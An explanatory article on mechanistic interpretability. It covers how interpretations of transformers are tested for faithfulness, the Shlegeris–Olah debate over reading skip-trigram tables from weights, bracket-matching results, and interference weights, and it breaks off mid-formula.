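# Does a summary of a network's weights describe what the network computes? How interpretations are tested

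## What it means for an interpretation to be faithful

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the calculation inside a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose details come from training on data, so nobody wrote down the method it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every number in a network, repeat any run exactly and alter any intermediate result. But researchers still cannot explain, in terms a person can follow, why the network does what it does. So they look for a simpler description, and then have to find out whether it is right.

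A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Each layer of the network uses its parameters to turn the previous layer's activations into new ones.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind language models such as GPT-3. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The account below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

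The transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector kept for each position in the text. Each later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier parts have added. Because each part adds its output to the stream, a researcher can multiply the output weights of an early part by the input weights of a much later one to get a direct connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

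Attention heads move information from one position to another. For the current token i and each token j up to and including it, a head computes a score from the two vectors. The softmax step raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives shares that sum to one. The head then adds to position i a mixture of what it copies from the other positions, weighted by those shares:

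score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ share(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

What an attention head copies from a token depends only on that token, but how much it copies depends on all the tokens in view, because their shares must add up to 100%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the last score rises to 2, the first token's share drops to 42%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one to record the shares and one with the shares frozen at the recorded values. In the second run, a head is a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but the frozen shares are correct only for the text that produced them.

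A feed-forward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes a result back. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

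Researchers believe that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many neurons, where it overlaps with others. They call this superposition, and it is one reason a single neuron or weight rarely has one clear meaning.

### Interpretations and the stand-ins that test them

An interpretation is a claim, simpler than the network, about how the network produces its outputs. It may be a short program, a circuit (a subset of the network's parts that supposedly carries out one behaviour), or a table of skip-trigrams (rules of the form "if token X came earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely next"). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim as an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the low-level details.

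The researcher sets how much error a simplification may contain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as faithful to within η if its output stays within an error of η on the inputs of a stated task. By that definition, a circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself, and several descriptions at different levels of detail can all be faithful.

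Most tests need a description that can run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for something close to pseudocode, detailed enough that one could imagine turning it into a working program. Researchers feed inputs to the running version, compare it with the network, and often study it in the network's place. One widely used stand-in is the transcoder, a wide layer trained to predict a network layer's outputs from that layer's inputs, with only a few of the transcoder's units active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace all of a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and call the result a replacement model. Their findings from studying it are directly about the replacement model and only indirectly about the original.

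### Three strengths of agreement

Take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. In 99% of its data a is larger; in the other 1%, b is larger by exactly 10. Suppose the network has a single internal unit, h, and works like this:

h = ReLU(b − a)

output = a + h

When a is larger, h is zero and the output is a. When b is larger, h supplies the difference.

Someone watching this network might say that it returns a. A program that just returns a matches the network's output on 99% of the data, but it follows a different rule. When a = 7 and b = 3, both return 7. If b is 9 instead, the network returns 9 while the program still returns 7.

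The 99% measures agreement on the tested inputs, which is the weakest property a description can have. The figure depends on the data as well as the description. If b were larger in half the test cases, agreement would fall to 50% with no change in the network or the description. A test's distribution is the range of inputs it draws on and how often each occurs; other kinds of input are out of distribution. The pair (7, 9) is out of distribution here, since b never exceeds a by 2 in the data. A large test would still reveal the failure, because it occurs in 1% of ordinary cases, but only if somebody examined the errors as well as the average. If b were never larger in the data, no test drawn from the data could reveal the failure. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a stronger property and needs a separate test.

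Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. A second network, with output b + ReLU(a − b), also returns the larger number. But if a = 7 and b = 3 and the internal unit is forced to zero, the original returns 7 and the second returns 3. A researcher using one as a stand-in for the other would predict every normal output correctly but mispredict the effect of this change. The strongest kind of agreement therefore requires both networks to respond in the same way to changes in their internal signals. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which put a list in the same order by different steps.

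These properties are usually called behavioural faithfulness, which means giving the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, and mechanistic faithfulness, which means reaching the outputs in the same way. Researchers disagree somewhat about how to define "the same way". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who use the term "explanatory" faithfulness, require the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations closely, layer by layer, over some distribution of data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition. Requiring a match at every step leaves less room for error. Olah remarks that sorting algorithms whose memory had to agree after every operation would probably be the same algorithm.

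This definition still depends on the data distribution. If the "it returns a" stand-in is given an internal unit that is always zero, its intermediate values also match the network's on 99% of the data. Ameisen and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they disturb both the network and their replacement model and compare the responses. For a single prompt, they can add correction terms that make all the replacement model's activations and outputs exactly equal the network's, but they note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare it to an approximation that fits a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The measure of faithfulness used by Gauderis and colleagues also allows the stricter test, since it can be applied to natural data or to data from interventions.

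*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) puts the general point in terms of causal inference. Observing a system supports claims about correlations, but claims about what would happen if someone changed part of it need evidence from changing it.

A weak description can still be useful, because faithfulness comes in degrees. *Causal Abstraction* lets the choice of measure depend on the use, and notes that safety may require a perfect interpretation on some kinds of input but not on others. The description "It returns a" would be good enough for estimating the network's average output, but useless for catching the 1% of cases where the network returns something else.

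### How researchers measure a mismatch

For the two-number network a tester can simply subtract one output from the other. A language model's output is a probability for every token, and there the common measure is the KL divergence. If the network gives option x the probability P(x) and the stand-in gives it Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the network gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the stand-in gives them 60% and 40%. Both favour the same token, so a test that only compared top choices would find no difference, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so the order matters. Researchers usually report an average over many inputs, which can hide a rare, large failure just as the 99% did.

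Ablation tests the inside. The researcher removes one component's contribution, lets the rest of the network run, and sees what changes. Something has to go where the contribution was. Zero ablation puts in zero, mean ablation the component's average value over some set of inputs, and resampling ablation the value it takes on another input. The choice can decide the verdict, as removing h from the two-number network shows:

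| Ablation of h | What replaces it | Outputs left exactly unchanged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 99% | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0% | about 0.20 |
| Resampling | 0 in 99% of draws, 10 in 1% | about 98% | about 0.20 |

Measured by exact matches, h seems to contribute almost nothing under zero or resampling ablation but seems essential under mean ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate replacements. Zero is the natural resting value of h, but there is usually no reason to expect that in a real model, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value.

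Mean and resampling ablation keep the network closer to its usual activations, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant. This helps a researcher who wants to study one narrow task and leave general grammar intact. But if a researcher took replacement values for h only from cases where a is larger, every replacement would be zero, and ablating h would have no effect on those cases.

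All of these methods can also put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. If we copy the value of h from the input (2, 12), which is 10, into a run on (7, 3), the network returns 17, which is neither 7 nor 3. No ordinary input combines a = 7, b = 3 and h = 10. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any intervention on an internal component pushes a model out of distribution in this way, because the altered combination of internal values has almost no chance of arising naturally. I think this is an awkward trade-off more than a flaw in any one method, because mechanistic faithfulness is about how the network responds to changes, and those changes mostly put it in states it never enters in normal use.

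Even when ablating a component has an effect, the ablation doesn't establish what the component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does). Zeroing h on the input (2, 12) changes the output from 12 to 2. This fits the true account, in which h carries the amount by which b exceeds a, but it fits equally well with h being a switch that selects b whenever h is above zero. Halving h distinguishes the two accounts, because the output should be 7 if h carries the amount and 12 if h is a switch.

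### Weights, activations, or both

A researcher can write a description from the weights alone. The weights are exact and cover every input. In the two-number network, they show that b has a route to the output, but not how often b affects the output. Olah notes that interpreting weights requires context about the inputs, because the inputs determine how the nonlinear steps behave. He adds that many sets of weights can produce the same function. For example, doubling the weights going into h and halving the one coming out leaves every output the same. So the size of a single weight can mean very little on its own.

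A researcher can also run the network on sample inputs and describe the activations, but this only shows what the network does on those inputs. With 100 random inputs to the two-number network, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) that b is never the larger. Then h is zero in every record, and the description "it returns a" fits all the evidence. A stand-in trained on recorded activations has the same weakness, because its training doesn't penalise wrong answers on cases missing from the records.

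Many methods combine weights and activations. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs in which the strength of a link is the activation of the source unit multiplied by the virtual weight from source to target. The weight is the same for every prompt, but the activation varies, so the strength of a link is specific to one prompt. In the two-number network, the link from h to the output has weight 1, so its strength equals the activation of h, which is 10 on the input (2, 12) and zero on (7, 3). A graph for (7, 3) would therefore leave out the one connection that lets the network return b.

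## Mathematical proof: a table read from the weights is not the model

The simplest transformer that can move information between tokens has one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward layer. If reading the weights is enough to understand any transformer, it should be enough for this one. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues claimed that it was. They described one-layer attention-only transformers as an ensemble of bigrams, which predict the next token from the current one, and skip-trigrams, which also use one earlier token. They wrote that a researcher could read the tables for both directly from the weights, without running the model.

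Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, later argued that this claim is mathematically false. He described a tiny one-layer transformer whose behaviour no set of bigrams and skip-trigrams can reproduce. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, accepted the example but disagreed about what follows from it.

### From weights to tables

The method is to multiply matrices together until there are tokens at both ends. Write W_E for the matrix that turns a token into its starting vector, and W_U for the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. A one-layer model adds the heads' outputs to the token's own vector and then applies W_U, so the logits split into separate terms:

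logits(i) = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ share(i, j) · W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ

Here tᵢ stands for token i, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The first term depends only on the current token, so W_U W_E is a table of bigrams. Each head then has two tables of its own, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

score table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

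copying table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

The score table (Elhage and colleagues call it the QK circuit) gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The copying table (the OV circuit) gives how much an earlier token raises or lowers each possible next token if the head attends fully to that earlier token. In the skip-trigram "keep … in mind", "keep" is the earlier token, "in" is the current one, and "mind" is the next. The head supports this skip-trigram if the score table has a large entry for "keep" and "in" and the copying table has a large entry from "keep" to "mind".

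Elhage and colleagues found many sensible rules this way. In one, if "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", the head raises the probability of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the probability of whatever token they attend to. The tables also explained some odd mistakes, including one that would be hard to understand from the model's outputs alone. A head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the attention score depends only on "keep" and the preposition, while the head's effect on the final word depends only on "keep" and that word.

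The paper included caveats. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A head's entry may be zero only because another head already does the same job. Scores for different current tokens also aren't on a common scale. Even so, the paper concluded that "we can simply read off skip-trigrams from the joint OV and QK matrices" and that no algorithmic mystery remained.

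Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the attention one token receives depends on every token up to the current one, because the softmax, which neither table includes, normalises each score against all the others.

### Four strings that defeat skip-trigrams

In Shlegeris's example, the model sees three characters and has to predict the fourth. Only four strings ever occur:

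ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

No single earlier character helps. Half of the strings with an A end in T and half end in F, and the same goes for B, C and D. The model has to use the first two characters in combination. Two attention heads can do it, with these scores and outputs when the current token is Q:

| Token attended to | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
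| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

If B is present, head 1 gives it almost all its attention and writes nothing. If B is absent, C or D has the highest remaining score, and head 1 writes the correct answer for strings starting with A. Head 2 does the same for strings starting with B.

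The huge scores make the arithmetic clean, but the model doesn't need them. Replace every 100,000 with 5, and let each T or F in the table stand for a copying entry of 10. On the input ACQ, head 1's scores for the three tokens are −5, 0 and −5, so C gets a share of 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁵), or 98.7%. Head 2's scores are 5, 0 and −5, so A gets 99.3% and C only 0.7%. The logit for T is then 0.987 × 10 and the logit for F is 0.007 × 10. All four cases come out right:

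| Input | Head 1 mostly attends to | Head 2 mostly attends to | Logit for T | Logit for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C (98.7%) | A (99.3%) | 9.87 | 0.07 |
| ADQ | D (98.7%) | A (99.3%) | 0.07 | 9.87 |
| BCQ | B (99.3%) | C (98.7%) | 0.07 | 9.87 |
| BDQ | B (99.3%) | D (98.7%) | 9.87 | 0.07 |

When the same two heads are read as a list of skip-trigrams, head 1 contains "C … Q → T" and "D … Q → F", and head 2 contains "C … Q → F" and "D … Q → T" with the same scores. Added together, these rules cancel out and give no prediction. The high scores for A and B determine the answer, but attending to A or B adds nothing to the output, so a search for skip-trigrams with large effects would miss them.

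No other choice of skip-trigrams does any better. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to the logits for each rule that applies. Let a be the total that an earlier A adds to the logit for T minus the logit for F, and define b, c and d in the same way. Let q be the contribution of Q itself, including any bigram. The four strings require:

- ACQ gives T: a + c + q > 0
- BDQ gives T: b + d + q > 0
- ADQ gives F: a + d + q < 0
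- BCQ gives F: b + c + q < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, but adding the last two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0. Both can't be true, so no such model exists. Position-specific rules don't help, because A and B always come first and C and D always come second. An additive model can get three of the four strings right, but not all four.

The proof depends on Shlegeris's definition of an "ensemble of skip-trigrams" as a model that adds up separate contributions, one for each pair of an earlier token and the current token. He considers this the most reasonable meaning of the phrase, and it matches how one would use a printed list of rules. Longer rules such as "A … C … Q → T" would solve these four strings. But he points out that for any fixed rule length, a one-layer transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that rules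 of that length cannot, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every score in the context.

### Whether the tables need the data

Shlegeris's second claim is that even if a model uses only skip-trigrams, nobody can establish this from the weights alone. His example can illustrate this. Suppose the two strings that start with B never occur. Head 1 then solves the task alone and behaves exactly like the rules "C … Q → T" and "D … Q → F". Its weights still contain the enormous score for B, which is never used. So the same tables describe a plain skip-trigram model on one set of data and something else on another.

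Shlegeris also imagined how this could happen in a real language model. A head might attend to nouns in news articles and suggest related nouns. Those suggestions would be wrong in Python code, so the head might attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it does. Suppose a noun has a score of 4, 20 other tokens have scores of 0, and a keyword has a score of 9. In a news article, the noun gets 73% of the attention. Adding one keyword reduces the noun's share to 0.7%, but the table entries linking the noun to its suggestions stay the same. Shlegeris didn't claim that any model works this way, but he wasn't willing to rule it out without evidence.

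Olah replied that the paper's description of independent skip-trigram models referred to separate heads working independently, and was never meant to say that the rules are independent of each other. He sees Shlegeris's example as competition between skip-trigrams and compares it to proteins. A protein has some affinity for binding to another, but a rival with a higher affinity can block it. It's still correct to say that the first protein has that affinity, as long as one remembers the rivals. He said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that the competition could produce behaviour like this.

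He is right that the tables leave out very little. Together with the softmax and the effects of position, they are an exact rewriting of the simplified model. For example, a head can return the largest number in a list by giving higher numbers higher scores and copying whatever it attends to. A reader can work out the whole method from its two tables by keeping in mind that the numbers compete for attention. But the tables also contain the rule "if 3 came earlier, predict 3", which is true of the list 3, 1, 2 and false of the list 3, 7, 5. Shlegeris refutes the idea that one can look up an entry and know what it does. His standard is that a parameter is understandable only if its role is clear without further facts about the other parameters or the data, and these parameters do not meet it.

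The two also differ about what an explanation is for. Olah separates a "global story", such as a full list of binding affinities, from an "on distribution story", such as a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The on distribution story is shorter and shows what usually matters, but the global story can predict what happens in unusual conditions, although it takes more work to use. Olah cares most about whether models will be safe in conditions unlike their training. He was especially worried about explanations built on narrow sets of inputs, as in some work with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps signals that should be equivalent if a description is correct.

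His evidence was an early project of his at Anthropic. He studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he quickly found patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, he found that the components he had thought were doing arithmetic were also doing other things, and often mainly other things. He called the investigation casual and gave no measurements. His failure differs from the one Shlegeris described, because Olah had watched the network run on too few kinds of input, whereas a reader of the tables hasn't watched it run at all.

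Olah also sees value in data. He compares it to traces of a running program, which anyone reverse-engineering the program would want. He concedes that the weights alone don't distinguish useful rules from accidents. "Keep … in mind" and "keep … in bay" are both real entries in the table, and only knowledge of English makes the second one a bug. (He suspected that superposition might explain such entries, which would make them what later researchers call interference weights.) He proposes starting with a global account and then restricting it to the inputs that actually occur. This works well for the four strings because there are only four combinations to check. With 50,000 tokens and long texts, most of the work is finding out which combinations matter.

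### How well the tables fit trained models

A transformer that can break the rules might rarely do so. Shlegeris thought ordinary training would easily find his two-head solution, but the only measurement he had from real language models was informal. Participants in REMIX, an interpretability research programme, had tried describing trained models with bigrams and skip-trigrams, and he summed up their results as "somewhat but not excellently described".

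Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, measured something close to this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each attention head, they took 100 features of its output and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. They call these skip-gram rules, and they are similar to skip-trigrams. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active on "then" if "If" came earlier.

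For most features, about 100 such rules gave a good description. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less well. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 passages where a feature was most active with 100 random passages where it was inactive. It left out the many passages with moderate activity, where a rule is more likely to be only partly right.

The same researchers also searched for the competition that Shlegeris described. Starting from a feature's strongest rule, they looked for a distractor, a feature on an earlier token that attracts even more attention from the current token but weakens the output feature. For example, one feature responds to the "com" at the end of a web address when that token attends to the "://" near the beginning. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from the "://" and the feature weakens.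 Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule because the feature partly depends on "twitter" being absent.

Distractors were common, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of the features described by skip-gram rules. The search counted a distractor only if it pushed the output down, so B in Shlegeris's example, which writes nothing, wouldn't count. To check that distractors have a real effect, the researchers added a distracting word to the start of passages that had activated first-layer features. Activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy of the word.

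In natural text, only 5% to 25% of the passages that matched a rule also contained its distractor. The rule alone is therefore a fair guide most of the time, though how often it misleads depends on the data. Features are commonly labelled by reading the passages where they are most active. This method will tend to miss distractors, because a distractor keeps a passage out of that list.

Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, including a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. A rule that checks only whether "games" came earlier cannot express this. Whether the number of repetitions matters depends on the competing scores. A second copy changes almost nothing if "games" already has nearly all of the attention, but it nearly doubles the word's effect if "games" has only a small share.

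*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes what looks like a trained counterpart to the four strings. The task reduces sentences like "When John and Mary …, John gave … to" to bare names. The input is two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model has to produce the name that appeared only once. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads, accuracy was perfect. Adhikari argues that skip-trigrams can't do the task and presents the result as support for Shlegeris.

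That is true only if the rules ignore position, and Shlegeris's proof allows for rules that use it. For example, the rules can give one point each to the names in the first and second places and minus one point to the name in the third. The repeated name and any names that never appeared then have zero points, and the correct name has one. In Adhikari's own analysis, the trained model looks rather like this sum, with one head mostly adding the two names together and the other mostly adding the correct name and subtracting the wrong one. When Adhikari trained the model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70%. So the experiment shows that two heads can learn something that one head didn't, but it doesn't show that the model needs competition between tokens.

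Other findings are more favorable to the tables. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studied a bilinear model, whose feed-forward layer multiplies pairs of inputs instead of applying a function like ReLU, which makes its weights easier to read. Among skip-trigrams ending in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 with the largest weights in one head had a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. A pattern this regular is very unlikely to be an accident. But it describes only the largest entries, and the large entries did not reveal the problem with the four strings.

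For larger language models, skip-trigrams may be too small a unit. In a 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research series, Anthropic's interpretability team reported significant evidence of attention superposition, in which a single behaviour is spread over several heads. A table for each head would then show only fragments of that behaviour. The team also found that attention features range continuously from carrying a single dimension of information, as a skip-trigram would, to carrying a great many, as wholesale copying would. It had thought they might fall mainly at the two extremes.

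### Different weights for the same function

Another problem with reading weights is that many sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with all the weights going into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. Two networks can therefore behave identically even when almost all their corresponding weights differ.

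The scale of a neuron's weights is arbitrary too, as with the doubled and halved weights around h in the two-number network. Any positive factor c works in place of 2, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Take a neuron with incoming weights 3 and −2 and an outgoing weight of 4. On the inputs (1, 1), it contributes 4 × ReLU(3 − 2) = 4. With c = 100, the incoming weights become 300 and −200, the outgoing weight becomes 0.04, and the neuron still contributes 0.04 × ReLU(300 − 200) = 4. This rescaling could move the neuron from the bottom to the top of a ranking by incoming weight size without changing the network's output.

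The change does not alter the products along a path, because 3 × 4 and 300 × 0.04 are both 12. This is an advantage of the tables that Elhage and colleagues built. As they point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Each matrix would look different, but the score table and the copying table would stay the same, because they run from tokens to tokens and the rotations cancel.

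Even there, adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. A score of 100 may be the highest in its context or the lowest. Scores can be meaningfully compared only for the same current token, and only comparisons with other tokens in the same text affect the shares.

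### Bracket matching

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested whether different solutions to the same task look alike. The inputs are strings of brackets of several types that must nest properly, so that "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook algorithm uses a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. A transformer working this way should attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention patterns of that kind.

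Wen and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under some technical assumptions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length if and only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer's attention. They call this the balance condition.

Two strings show why the pairs must cancel. One is "[" followed by a thousand copies of "()", and the other is "(" followed by the same thousand copies. The outer bracket must be closed by "]" in the first string and ")" in the second. Let u be the unmatched bracket's contribution to the attention output and r the leftover from each matched pair. The total is u + 1000r, which the model then rescales to a standard length. Unless r is zero, the leftovers outweigh u as the number of pairs grows, and the model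 loses the information about which bracket is still open. For models that are only nearly perfect on strings of length N, the researchers proved a looser version, in which the leftover must stay within a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including equal attention to everything. With equal attention, each closing bracket can cancel its partner in the sum, leaving only the unmatched opening brackets, each marked with its depth. The feed-forward layer can then pick out the deepest one. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and these exceeded 99% accuracy even though their attention patterns show no trace of bracket matching.

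Their other proof concerns single weight matrices. With high probability, setting the right weights to zero in a large transformer with random weights makes it approximate any given transformer of a certain smaller size. For any one matrix in the large network, there are two choices of zeros that agree completely on that matrix but produce networks that compute different things. This is possible because the large network has spare layers that only pass their input along, and these can be at any depth, including the chosen matrix's depth. The result rules out conclusions about what a whole network does from one matrix in isolation. It doesn't apply to the tables of Elhage and colleagues, which combine several matrices.

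Training could still favour the stack-like pattern, so the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not show the pattern. The researchers then compared the attention patterns of models that differed only in their random starting weights, using the sum of squared differences on one 16-bracket string. With 40 starting points, the average difference was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random attention patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only bracket type and depth, the difference dropped to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on how much freedom the architecture leaves.

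Because the balance condition allows so many attention patterns, models with different patterns may still use the same algorithm. The models also hadn't fully learned the bracket rule. They did far worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length, and those that departed most from the balance condition tended to do worst. Adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy on long strings. The balance condition is also a fact about weights, but it involves the first layer's outputs and two of the second layer's matrices together. It helped predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar inputs, while the attention patterns did not.

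Wen and colleagues say that their results don't rule out interpretable attention patterns or contradict attempts to work out the full circuit of a particular model. Their proofs establish which solutions exist, and the 40 training runs showed which ones training tends to find. The four strings have a similar limit. One counterexample can refute a claim about every one-layer transformer, but it doesn't show how often a trained language model departs from its skip-trigrams, or by how much. The distractor counts, which came from running GPT-2 small on text, are a first attempt to estimate this.

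## Measurements on trained weights: large connections that do not matter

In a trained model, it can be a mistake to start with the largest entries in a table of millions. One reason is that tokens compete for attention, which is why skip-trigram tables fail. But even a direct connection from the current token to a possible next one, with no attention head involved, can be large and have no useful effect.

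Such a connection is a virtual weight. For example, each entry in the bigram table W_U W_E is the virtual weight from one token to another token's logit. Training changes these entries only indirectly, by adjusting W_E and W_U, whose product is the whole table.

### Why superposition forces unwanted connections

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a space with only two dimensions and then recover each of them. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. But that table needs three independent directions, and the space has two. The most even arrangement points the features 120° apart, which gives these virtual weights:

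| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If feature 1 is active alone with strength 1, the outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the result is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the outputs receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come out at half strength. The −0.5 entries cause errors only when features occur together. If that is rare, they cause less error overall than leaving out a feature would.

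Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the same effect in a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was active 2% of the time. They trained two copies from different random starts. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both copies, but the unwanted weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

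In that model a reader could ignore the small weights. The researchers therefore built a harder version in which wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of wanted connections. When they trained this version to convergence, it didn't keep all the properties they were looking for. They presented the whole note as preliminary and asked readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

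Olah and colleagues also offered two competing definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the network had room for every connection. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, where the loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct next token). The −0.5 entries count as interference under both definitions, but only the second classifies each whole weight as wanted or unwanted.

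### Two scores for 331 million weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss test to a real but very small language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Its bigram table has 16.8 million entries, all computed from the 2.1 million parameters in W_E and W_U.

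The researchers replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → logit | 21 million |
| Current token or position → transcoder feature | 21 million |
| Transcoder feature → logit | 17 million |
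| Attended token or position, through a head → logit | 84 million |
| Attended token or position, through a head → transcoder feature | 84 million |
| Attention scores between pairs of tokens or positions | 105 million |

The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original because a correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors. This correction isn't part of any virtual weight, so the scores don't include it. Olah also warns that a transcoder may use a different mechanism from the layer it replaces, but the direct connections from tokens to logits don't pass through the transcoder.

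Turner and colleagues gave these weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit at one position in the text, and p lists the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Var_p(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, weighted by the probabilities in p, and E averages over the text. A weight is effective if it often changes the logits of plausible next tokens relative to each other. Adding the same amount to every logit scores zero because it doesn't change the softmax output. The score estimates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight.

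For a weight that feeds a single logit j, the formula becomes simpler:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The number s is the source's activation. If the source is a token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. A large weight can therefore score close to zero if its source is rare, or if its target is almost impossible whenever the source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the rise at one position is:

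change in loss = log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)

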